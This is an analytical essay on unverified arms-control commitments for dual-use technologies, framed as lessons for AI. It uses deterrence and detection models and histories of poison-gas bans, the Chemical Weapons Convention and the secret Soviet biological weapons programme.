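# Unverified Commitments on Dual-Use Technology: The Historical Record and Its Lessons for AI

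## What an unverified commitment is and why dual-use technology strains it

An unverified commitment is a public promise of restraint that others have no agreed way to check. States, companies and scientists have made such promises about poison gas, biological weapons, nuclear explosions and computer hacking. Since 2023 AI companies have made them about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some kept their promises, while others broke them for years without outsiders being able to show it. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a treaty without inspectors, and secretly ran a biological weapons programme.

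The promise must be public, but it can take almost any form, such as a treaty, a president's announcement, a company policy, or a moratorium, which is a declared and usually temporary halt to an activity. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War on a tacit understanding. That restraint does not count as a commitment here because neither side had made a promise it could break. Lamberth and Scharre also judge that legal status has little effect on whether arms control works, since states have broken binding treaties and kept to informal arrangements.

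Verification has a broad and a narrow meaning. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines it broadly as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply, which would include spying. The narrow meaning is the useful one for sorting commitments, and covers only agreed measures such as inspections or data exchange. States can also watch each other without the other side's help, using tools such as satellites and seismometers, which are called national technical means. A commitment can therefore be unverified in the narrow sense and still easy to watch. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that between the world wars the great powers limited their largest warships without any inspections, because espionage could reliably check the limits.

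A commitment can turn out in four ways:

- Kept. The party does what it promised. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban on blinding laser weapons as a success so far.
- Covert violation. The party breaks the commitment in secret while still professing to keep it, as the Soviet Union did.
- Open abandonment. The party publicly withdraws from the commitment or rewrites it. In April 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had signed and never ratified.
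- Literal compliance. The party keeps the wording and defeats the purpose. The laser ban covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so a state could field a laser designed for some other job that blinds people anyway.

"Kept" is the hardest of these verdicts to reach. When nobody can check, a secret violation leaves the same record as a kept promise unless a defector reveals it or evidence turns up in an archive. Any list of kept promises may therefore include undiscovered violations.

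### Seeing, proving and punishing a breach

Arguments about verification often conflate the ability to detect a breach with the ability to prove it or to punish the violator. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the American research institute RAND, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator who expects to gain more from the evasion than they will lose from the consequences. He returned to the point in a 1961 article, and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, tested it against forty years of practice.

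Roberts's examples show how a case can stall between suspicion and proof. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to win support for the charge, and many allies concluded that they could not trust it to get the evidence right. Roberts plausibly adds that allies may also find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to act on it. If he is right, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an accusation failed because the evidence was weak or because allies did not want to act.

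Proof of a violation does not by itself lead to punishment either. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's breach of it, and that East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. When a violation threatens only some of the parties, the others have little reason to respond.

### When cheating pays

A small model makes the relation between detection and punishment exact. Take a party that cares only about being caught. Cheating brings it a gain G. With probability p others catch it, and it then suffers a loss L. It keeps its promise if

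p × L > G.

If the gain from cheating is G = 10 and the loss from being caught is L = 40 (the units are arbitrary), deterrence requires a detection probability p above 25%. Detection can therefore fail most of the time and still deter. UNIDIR takes the same view, reasoning that a would-be violator can never be completely certain of going unnoticed. If L rises to 200, any p above 5% is enough. But if L is only 8, no level of detection deters, because the violator gains more than it loses even when it is certain to be caught. The handbook likewise recognizes that detection will not deter a party that does not mind being caught, and it concludes that verification cannot replace enforcement.

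Iklé's 1961 article, as Roberts recounts it, considers a case in which the injured side responds only by restoring the military balance that would have existed without the agreement. The cheater then loses exactly what it gained, so L equals G, and p × L is less than G for any p below 100%. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Deterrence requires a penalty that goes beyond restoring the balance, but such a penalty also hurts the side that imposes it, and Iklé doubted that many governments would make that sacrifice.

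If L is the loss from actual punishment, p must be the chance that others see the breach, prove it and punish it. If they have an 80% chance of seeing it, a 50% chance of proving what they have seen and a 50% chance of punishing what they have proved, then p is 20%. That falls short of the 25% in the example, even though the monitoring is good.

The model also covers open withdrawal. A party that withdraws in public is certain to be seen, but it usually loses less than a party caught lying. Suppose the gain is 18, the loss from being caught is 40, and the loss from open withdrawal is 15. At p = 25%, secret cheating nets 8 on average and withdrawal nets 3, so the party cheats. At p = 50%, secret cheating nets minus 2 on average and withdrawal still nets 3, so the party withdraws. In this example, better monitoring leads the party to withdraw openly instead of cheating secretly, but it doesn't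 lead the party to comply.

Coe and Vaynman work out a formal version of the detection problem. One state can invest in new arms at a cost k, and in any period the investment succeeds with probability λ. Success is visible to everyone. If it fails, the other state still detects the attempt with probability τ. A deal that relies on the watcher's own intelligence is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

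The left side corresponds to p × L. The bracketed term is the chance that cheating is revealed, either because it succeeds or because the watcher notices it, and S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. The right side corresponds to G. It is the advantage of being newly armed (W) over being caught and punished (V), times the chance of success, minus the cost. The factor δ discounts the future. The formal version adds a ceiling on L, so penalties cannot rise without limit to make up for poor detection. The watcher can reward compliance with at most S, because a larger reward would leave it better off without the deal, and it can threaten to withdraw only what it was giving.

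In both versions, the party is calculating and has something to gain by breaking its promise. Real parties sometimes keep promises because they never much wanted what the promise forbids. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, which means G is near zero. Those successes are therefore poor evidence of whether parties keep promises they are tempted to break. Lamberth and Scharre also emphasize reciprocity, the fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. Reciprocity creates an L without any court or sanctions committee, but only if the rival notices the violation.

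### What silence proves

Monitoring is also meant to reassure. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a party is cheating, looks for evidence, and finds none. Assume also that the monitoring never falsely flags an honest party. How much should the observer's suspicion fall?

Suppose 300 of 1,000 such parties cheat. If the observer's chance of catching a cheat, p, is 5%, the observer catches 15 and misses 285. Those 285 make up about 29% of the 985 clean results, so a clean result lowers the estimated chance of cheating by only about one percentage point, from 30%. If p is 80%, the observer catches 240 and misses 60, and cheats make up about 8% of the 760 clean results. In general, if q is the suspected chance of cheating beforehand, the chance after a clean result is q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + (1 − q)].

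Deterring a violation and reassuring an observer require different detection rates. A rate just above 25% is enough to deter the calculating party with G = 10 and L = 40. An observer who does not know those values, and who gets a clean result at that rate, would still put the chance of a violation at 24%. Ten independent looks over time, each with a 5% detection rate, would bring the estimate down to about 20%. But repeated looks are seldom independent, since a hiding place that works one year tends to work the next, so waiting usually reassures the observer less than this calculation suggests.

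Iraq before the 2003 war shows the harm that can follow when a lack of evidence is uninformative. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons by 2003. American intelligence nevertheless concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes continued. Iraq had hidden so much before that the lack of direct evidence surprised nobody and revealed almost nothing about whether it had stopped. The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War and planned to resume work once sanctions ended. UNIDIR lists the chance to demonstrate compliance among the purposes of verification, and a party that is telling the truth has no such chance under an unverified commitment.

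### Why dual-use technology is hard to check

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Nearly everything armies use is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains little. International relations scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe replaced the yes-or-no label with two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's permitted use from its forbidden use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how far its civilian and military production overlap, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert it. A battleship looks different from a freighter, but a microbe grown for a weapon can look just like one grown for a vaccine.

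Integration is how widely a technology is used across the economy and the armed forces. The more integrated the technology, the more an inspector would learn about things the agreement doesn't cover. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about tanks or aircraft, but one in a drone factory may learn trade secrets and get a good idea of how many drones the country could build in a war.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 armament technologies along these lines. Because some of them changed character over time, the 24 technologies yield 29 episodes.

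| | Low integration | High integration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles to agreement (2 episodes): long-range missiles from 1970, early space technology | Inspections would reveal too much, but states can often do without them or restrict them (16 episodes): warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to distinguish | Checking usually takes inspections, which states can often tolerate (6 episodes): nuclear technology, chemical technology | Checking takes inspections that states will not tolerate (5 episodes): cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

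Long-range rockets are the most instructive case, because the military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launching facilities, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the first agreement to limit strategic arms followed. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. As spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, a vehicle that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

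When distinguishability is low, honest parties also trigger alarms, so others can see suspicious activity and still be unable to prove cheating. The earlier example of 1,000 parties and an 80% detection rate assumed no false alarms. If half of the honest parties ran laboratories that looked just as suspicious as the cheats', the alarms would cover 240 cheats and 350 honest parties. An alarm would then raise the probability that a party is cheating from 30% to only about 41%.

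Nuclear technology shows how states can verify commitments when integration is low. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so observing it from outside reveals little about which it is making. States therefore accepted safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They could accept them because the inspectors would learn little about the rest of their forces.

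The evidence is less clear-cut than the grid makes it look. Vaynman and Volpe coded the cases themselves, some categories are very broad (such as "motor vehicles"), and three of the six technologies in the lower left cell never produced an agreement either, in two cases probably for unrelated reasons. The lower right cell has one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count in favour of their theory because its verification is so poor. That reading is fair, but it leaves little that could have counted against the theory. They also study which agreements states reach and what monitoring those agreements include, not whether states then comply.

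Unverified commitments appear in both cells of the grid's right-hand column, the one where forbidden uses are easy to distinguish and the one where they are hard to distinguish. States leave out inspections when they do not need them, as with battleships, and also when they badly need them but cannot accept them, as with biological weapons. The texts of the two kinds of agreement may look alike, but the chance of detecting a violation is high in the first case and close to zero in the second. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) places AI in the lower right cell.

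### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman give more serious attention than most earlier work on arms control to why states don't simply let inspectors in. A state can make its arming as visible as it likes by opening its territory, and their model shows that if openness did no harm, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspectors with enough access to confirm that a banned weapon is absent may also learn how to attack the base or how weak the rest of the army is.

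A deal with inspections must therefore meet two conditions. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum level of openness. It also must not reveal so much that the watching side would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal, which sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum.

Their historical cases fit this quite well. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. Between the wars, France insisted on inspections to keep Germany militarily inferior, and Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

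The usual rival explanation is domestic politics, and some data seem to favour it. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examines why states sign arms control agreements and then fail to ratify them. It found that the intrusiveness of verification had no significant effect, and that more demanding verification was associated with a slightly smaller gap between signing and ratification. But the data include only agreements that exist, not treaties that failed in negotiation because no state would admit inspectors. The result therefore does little to weaken Coe and Vaynman's argument, which is mainly about deals that never happen.

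Where no level of openness satisfies both sides, the model predicts no deal. States have made promises in such cases anyway. Either states give up little by making these promises, or something the model leaves out, such as reciprocity or lack of interest in the weapon, leads them to keep their word.

### How common unverified commitments are

The best available count comes from a database of arms control agreements since 1817, maintained by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. Under verified compliance, an independent body has access and can confirm what states declare. Under demonstrated compliance, states report on themselves and nobody checks. Under consultation, the parties can raise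 concerns but have no binding mechanism to resolve them. The lowest level, no oversight at all, is the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements.

The figure measures oversight, not compliance, so it is not a failure rate. It is also preliminary. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page, it came from a two-day online sprint in April 2026 involving more than 20 teams. Some of the classifications are open to question. Wan and colleagues list the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks among the achievements of an era of independent inspection, but Lamberth and Scharre report that the superpowers checked those agreements with their own intelligence. Wan and colleagues also call the missing oversight a political choice. That is surely true of some agreements, but the interwar naval limits show that states may skip inspections because they can monitor each other well enough without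 them.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues from the same sprint, treats verification as a matter of degree. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on criteria such as how intrusive inspections may be and whether a state can refuse them. The team chose the weights itself, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. START I, the American-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, and the team attributes low scores like this more to the politics of the negotiation than to the danger of the weapon.

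## Promises not to use poison gas, 1899 to 1988

States promised in 1899 and again in 1925 not to use poison gas in war, and neither promise came with inspectors. The 1899 promise failed within a year of the outbreak of the First World War. After the 1925 promise, Italy, Japan and Iraq gassed enemies who had little or no gas of their own, but the main powers in Europe refrained from gas warfare throughout the Second World War.

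### The 1899 Declaration and Ypres

The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, agreed at The Hague on 29 July 1899, committed its parties not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". It bound them only in wars among themselves and lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined the fighting.

The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate argued that gas was untested and might prove decisive without causing needless suffering. Britain then declined because the American refusal meant there was no consensus, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of the negotiations (Zanders, 2025). Britain joined eight years later, in a note of 30 August 1907 (UK Foreign Office, 1907).

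The same conference banned poison and poisoned weapons without any discussion. Zanders explains that this ban didn't cover gas because the delegates thought of poison as a natural substance from a more primitive age, and of asphyxiating gas as a product of modern science. Gas was therefore covered only by the new rule, which was narrower than the old one against poison and applied only to projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas. A shell that scattered both gas and splinters arguably fell outside it.

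Germany used the word "projectiles" as a loophole on 22 April 1915. Near the Belgian town of Ypres, its troops opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry about 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The cloud killed or injured some 6,000 French troops, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the Declaration covered only gas delivered by projectile.

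This claim of literal compliance was weak because Germany had already fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops in October 1914 and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions in January 1915. Neither barrage had any effect. France had tried tear gas grenades in August 1914.

The British government accepted Germany's reading of the text but rejected the conclusion Germany drew from it. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, told the House of Commons that the Declaration named only projectiles, but that "obviously the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition" (Hansard, 1915). A few months later, Britain itself released chlorine from cylinders at the Battle of Loos. Both sides were soon firing gas shells and had stopped pretending to observe the Declaration.

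Germany could readily use chlorine as a weapon because it was an ordinary industrial product. *A Suffocating Nature* (Johnson, 2013) notes that German chemical companies had come to dominate Europe by the turn of the century. Dye makers already produced chlorine in bulk and shipped it in steel cylinders, so the army didn't need a new substance or new plants. Anyone watching a German chlorine works in early 1915 would have struggled to tell a civilian order from a military one.

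That uncertainty may have helped cause the first attack. Scharre and Lamberth report that Germany feared France would use gas first, and that American newspaper stories about a French gas shell, which later proved false, may have added to that fear. The Declaration provided no way for Germany to find out what France was preparing or for France to reassure Germany.

By the end of the war the belligerents had fired 66 million gas shells. Scharre and Lamberth put the deaths from gas at about 90,000, less than 1% of the war's 17 million dead. Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, gives an estimate of half a million victims in all. Together these figures imply that about 18% of victims died, far higher than the 3.3% in the official British count of 180,983 gassed and 6,062 dead. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on Zanders's website The Trench, adds that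 the British statistics left out whole categories of victims. None of these totals deserves much confidence. Between the wars, advocates of gas nonetheless used the low official death rate to argue that gas was humane.

### A ban on use alone

The victors considered controlling production and gave up. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22, an expert subcommittee concluded that nobody could restrict the manufacture of war gases, because several had large and growing peacetime uses. It also concluded that nobody could supervise research into new ones. It proposed banning gas attacks only on cities and other groups of non-combatants, which would have made gas a lawful weapon against armies. The American delegation overrode its own experts by appealing to public opinion, and secured a full ban on use. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its submarine clauses and did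 not ratify it.

In 1925 the United States tried again, proposing at a Geneva conference on the arms trade to ban the export of gas for war. The delegates could not separate military exports from commercial ones, since the compounds were the same. States without a chemical industry also objected that an export ban would stop them from buying gas while their industrial neighbours went on making it. Italy's delegate, General de Marinis, argued that a ban on trade mattered far less than a general promise not to use gas, a promise Italy broke ten years later. Zanders recounts de Marinis's argument in a shorter chapter that shares the title of his history.

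The result was the Geneva Protocol, a single page that prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war. It took effect in February 1928. It does not limit development, production or stockpiling, and it has no inspectors, complaints procedure or penalties.

Zanders stresses that the Protocol worked as a contract. It bound the parties only towards each other, and many governments declared on joining that they would no longer consider themselves bound if an enemy or an enemy's ally used gas. A state could therefore lawfully keep a stockpile and threaten to retaliate with it. In the earlier model's terms, the victim was expected to impose the loss L that deters a violation. A victim without gas had to rely on other states to impose that loss.

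### Ethiopia, China and Iran

Italy used gas in its war against Ethiopia from 1935 to 1937, although both states were parties to the Protocol. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy over the invasion, but these did not cover oil. The League added no penalty for the gas and lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italian troops had taken the Ethiopian capital.

Japan's use of gas against China is a legally different case because Japan had signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970. That may be why Zanders leaves China off his list of notable breaches, but Japan still broke a public promise. It used small amounts of gas, according to Scharre and Lamberth, and China had none to retaliate with. In May 1938 the League's Council responded with a resolution that recalled the general condemnation of gas and asked governments to send in any information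 they had. The resolution carried no penalty, and Japan had announced its departure from the League five years earlier.

Iraq used gas against Iran during their war of 1980 to 1988, and against its own Kurdish population. Scharre and Lamberth report extensive use by both sides, but Iran's use is disputed. United Nations experts investigated, and in 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq's use of gas but imposed no sanctions for it. The war also led the UN to set up a standing mechanism for the Secretary-General to investigate alleged chemical attacks.

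In January 1989 a conference in Paris tried to restore the Protocol's authority. Zanders reports that the ban was afterwards understood to cover internal wars too. Until then, one could argue from the wording that a government gassing its own citizens had not broken the Protocol.

In all three wars, outsiders learned of the gas while the fighting was still going on. An attack leaves casualties, survivors and contaminated ground, so a state that uses gas on any scale can seldom hide it, even if it denies it. The chance of being caught, p in the earlier model, then depends almost entirely on whether anyone will punish the violator. With the earlier values of G = 10 and L = 40, if everyone sees and proves the attack but the chance of punishment is only 10%, the violator gains 10 and expects to lose 4. Inspectors could not have changed that result, though stronger sanctions might have.

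### Why the main powers in Europe held back

Every major power had chemical weapons when the Second World War began. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Yet Scharre and Lamberth record only a few isolated incidents of battlefield use in Europe, all involving German and Polish troops in Poland. These may have been unauthorized or accidental, and they did not escalate.

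Fear of retaliation is the most common explanation for restraint, and the pattern of breaches supports it. Italy and Japan used gas on opponents who could not retaliate with it, and so did Iraq, at least early in its war with Iran. The strongest evidence comes from Germany. Its government murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust, so moral aversion to gas can hardly explain why it did not use gas on armies that had their own.

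But the same pattern may also have arisen because opponents without gas usually lacked masks and protective clothing too, which made gas far more effective against them. Fear of retaliation also did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities, so something else must have made gas different.

Scharre and Lamberth answer that gas had little military value. In 1915 commanders were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches and did not yet know what gas could do. By 1939 they knew that it would not decide a battle between protected armies, and that using it first would mainly bring retaliation in kind. This explanation is persuasive, but it can be overstated. Scharre and Lamberth also point out in the same CNAS report that just having to fight in masks slows soldiers down and spoils their aim. The gain G was therefore small but probably not zero, and near-certain retaliation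 was enough to outweigh it.

Another explanation is that the armies were not ready for gas warfare. The size of the stockpiles and Germany's continued work on new agents count against this. But armies also needed training and equipment to fight with gas, so unreadiness may help to explain restraint in 1939 and 1940. It is much less convincing for 1944 or 1945, because any government that wanted to prepare had had years to do so.

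The norm itself looks weak on its own. Britain planned to use gas against occupied ports if Germany invaded, and the United States, which did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, contemplated using it in an invasion of Japan. Zanders suggests that the norm had a slower effect, because governments that had announced they would not use gas first found it harder to justify spending on it, and gas gradually became marginal in military doctrine. If so, the norm caused some of the unreadiness. That is plausible, but he leaves the detailed analysis of national decisions to later work.

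The Protocol also gave governments a simple rule against any use of gas, and both sides would know if it was broken. By contrast, the rules that states drafted in 1923 to protect civilians from bombing allowed attacks near the front if the target was important enough, and they required pilots to distinguish military targets in the middle of cities. States never formally adopted those rules, and restraint on bombing did not last. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the Protocol was a useful focal point but not the decisive factor, which fits the evidence.

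### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Attacks were visible, so a ban on use could do without inspectors, but a ban on possession needed them because a state can hide a stockpile for years. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans development, production and stockpiling as well as use. Its parties accept these bans "under any circumstances", which means giving up the right to retaliate in kind that the Protocol had left them.

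The Convention also addresses the problem that negotiators in the 1920s could not solve. It defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so a toxic chemical is legal in a factory but illegal in a weapon. This closes the gap in the wording, but inspectors must still judge what a plant's owner intends. States declare their stocks and relevant facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors verify that the weapons are destroyed and visit civilian chemical plants.

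The system has worked very well for declared weapons. Scharre and Lamberth report that states had destroyed 99% of declared stockpiles under OPCW verification by 2022. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023.

Syria, a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1968, used nerve agents and chlorine against its own population between 2013 and 2018. After a UN mission confirmed chemical weapons use in August 2013, Russia and the United States pressed Syria into joining the Convention. The OPCW oversaw the destruction of the stocks Syria declared, but the declaration could not be trusted, and the attacks continued. OPCW investigations of the attacks led to international sanctions and restrictions on Syria's rights as a member, a firmer response than Italy or Iraq had faced for using gas. The inspectors still had not prevented the attacks, and no inspectorate could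 have removed all the chlorine from a country that needs it to treat drinking water.

Russia's record raises a similar doubt. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility. Zanders also lists Russia's invasion of Ukraine among the wars in which a party has broken the Geneva Protocol by using chemical weapons.

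## The Soviet biological weapons programme under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and acquisition of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and signed it in April 1972. The Soviet weapons programme violated the convention from the day it took effect in March 1975 until at least March 1992. Western governments suspected violations for years but had no witness from inside the programme until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

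### The American renunciation and the British draft

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a UNIDIR study of unilateral initiatives (Bidgood and Revill 2026), traces the decision largely to the weak military case for the weapons. American tests had shown that a large biological attack was feasible, but Nixon's science advisers judged the weapons slow, unreliable in the field and of little use as a deterrent, and the country also had a large nuclear arsenal. Officials worried that poorer states might acquire biological weapons, and critics were attacking the government for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

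The United States appears to have kept this promise, with one known lapse. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, with reporters watching, and converted the facilities to other work. In 1975 a Senate inquiry found that CIA staff had kept a small store of toxin against Nixon's order. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement submitted to the House of Representatives, reports that Soviet intelligence, which had strong reason to look, never located an offensive programme in the United States after 1971. But the United States had little use for the weapon it gave up, so its record shows little about whether states keep promises to give up weapons they value.

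Britain had suggested in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and it presented a draft treaty in the summer of 1969. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty for both until 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then settled the text largely between themselves. Leitenberg reports that they deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. They presented identical texts on 5 August 1971.

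The Convention does not ban research, which made its lack of inspections more serious. It allows states to hold dangerous microbes for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so lawful work differs from a weapons programme only in purpose and quantity, which makes the two very hard to distinguish. A party that suspects a violation can consult the other side or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

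### Why states signed without inspections

The United States had already given up its biological weapons and did not plan to rebuild them, whatever Moscow did. Even a Soviet promise it could not check therefore looked like a small gain, made without giving up anything more. Bidgood and Revill add that both governments seem to have used the talks to prepare for the nuclear negotiations they cared about more. Nixon privately dismissed the Convention and was unlikely to hold up a nuclear agreement over inspections of a weapon his advisers considered nearly useless.

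This reasoning depended on the Soviet Union valuing the weapons as little as the United States did, so that its gain from cheating, G in the earlier model, would also be small. The Convention also removed the threat of retaliation in kind, which had probably helped to restrain gas warfare, because a state that cheated would face opponents who had destroyed their own biological weapons. American nuclear weapons might deter a biological attack, but they did nothing to deter secret possession.

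### The expansion behind a civilian front

The Soviet programme dated from 1928 and had stagnated by the late 1960s, partly because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics for decades. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how the chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Politburo, argued that new genetic engineering techniques had military uses. His chief military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme.

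At the end of 1971, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had presented the joint treaty text less than five months earlier, and its diplomats signed the treaty a little over three months after the approval. The Soviet leadership therefore joined the treaty in bad faith.

The ministries of defence, agriculture and health carried out the expanded programme together with a new organization called Biopreparat. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to start production if the leadership expected a major war, so the programme's capacity was much larger than its stockpile.

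Biopreparat was officially a civilian biotechnology organization, but it answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff. The cover was believable because the Soviet Union had a large civilian industry that grew microbes for medicines and animal feed, and Biopreparat's institutes did some civilian work to support it. Employees who noticed too much heard a second cover story, that the secret work was defensive. At one institute, only about 30 of the roughly 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the work was offensive.

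American satellites could photograph fences, new buildings and a test range, but they could not show what was growing inside a fermenter or why. The photographs could help analysts choose which sites to worry about, but could not establish whether any of them broke the treaty. In their 900-page history of the programme, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reviews, Leitenberg and Zilinskas found American intelligence on the subject "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only somewhat better in the 1980s.

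### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals (now Yekaterinburg) where the army had a biological institute. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals. Anthrax infects livestock, so this was possible, and foreigners could not visit the city to check.

The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the outbreak with Moscow six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the accusations were harming the Convention and détente. Between 1986 and 1988, Soviet health officials gave presentations in Geneva and the United States attributing the outbreak to contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this explanation plausible.

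In 1992 the American biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city. They worked out where the victims had been on the day of the suspected release and found that most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military compound. Livestock had died farther out along the same line. Contaminated meat eaten in many different households could hardly have produced that pattern.

This evidence, published 15 years after the deaths, proved that the anthrax came from the compound. It did not by itself prove that the compound was making weapons, because a defensive laboratory may lawfully hold the same bacterium and could also release it by accident. An outbreak gives outsiders a reason to demand access, but a government that can refuse access can keep the cause in dispute for years.

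### The defector and the denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but October fits better with the protest that followed Pasechnik's debriefing.) He could explain that the civilian institutes worked for the military and that their work was for offensive purposes.

His knowledge still had limits. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers had no access to high-level decisions. Pasechnik, for instance, had heard from friends about a memorandum in which Ovchinnikov urged the expansion, but had never read it. Accounts of secret programmes can also be exaggerated. There were reports that the Soviet Union had biological warheads for intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence for them.

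The United States and Britain privately protested to Moscow in spring 1990. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, though other accounts give 15 May. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and other senior officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed.

Politburo documents that researchers obtained in 2006 show that he was lying. The Politburo had been discussing the programme since November 1986 under the name "Special Problems". By then, talks on a chemical weapons treaty had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and the leadership proposed to destroy its biological stockpiles but keep the rest of the programme. The destruction apparently began only in late 1989. The prospect of inspections can therefore influence a violator, although here its main effect was a plan to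 remove the most incriminating evidence.

Gorbachev accepted deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces over his generals' objections, but he did not end the biological weapons programme. Leitenberg points to his weak position in 1990 and 1991, when he faced food shortages, German reunification, independence movements and a challenge from Boris Yeltsin, and when military officials habitually lied to him. This explains his inaction in those years better than in 1986 to 1989. Another reason may be that openly closing a secret programme meant admitting a treaty violation, whereas cutting missiles was a diplomatic success.

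The American and British governments also kept their evidence quiet, in part because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev further. They clearly faced Iklé's problem of what to do after detection. They believed their witness and were sure of the violation, but their other dealings with the Soviet Union mattered more to them.

### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral visits

Yeltsin took office as leader of an independent Russia in January 1992. Under American pressure, he publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. Russia later acknowledged that the programme had continued until March 1992. It took almost 18 years from the Central Committee's decision for an insider to reach the West, and just over 20 for a head of government to admit that the programme had existed.

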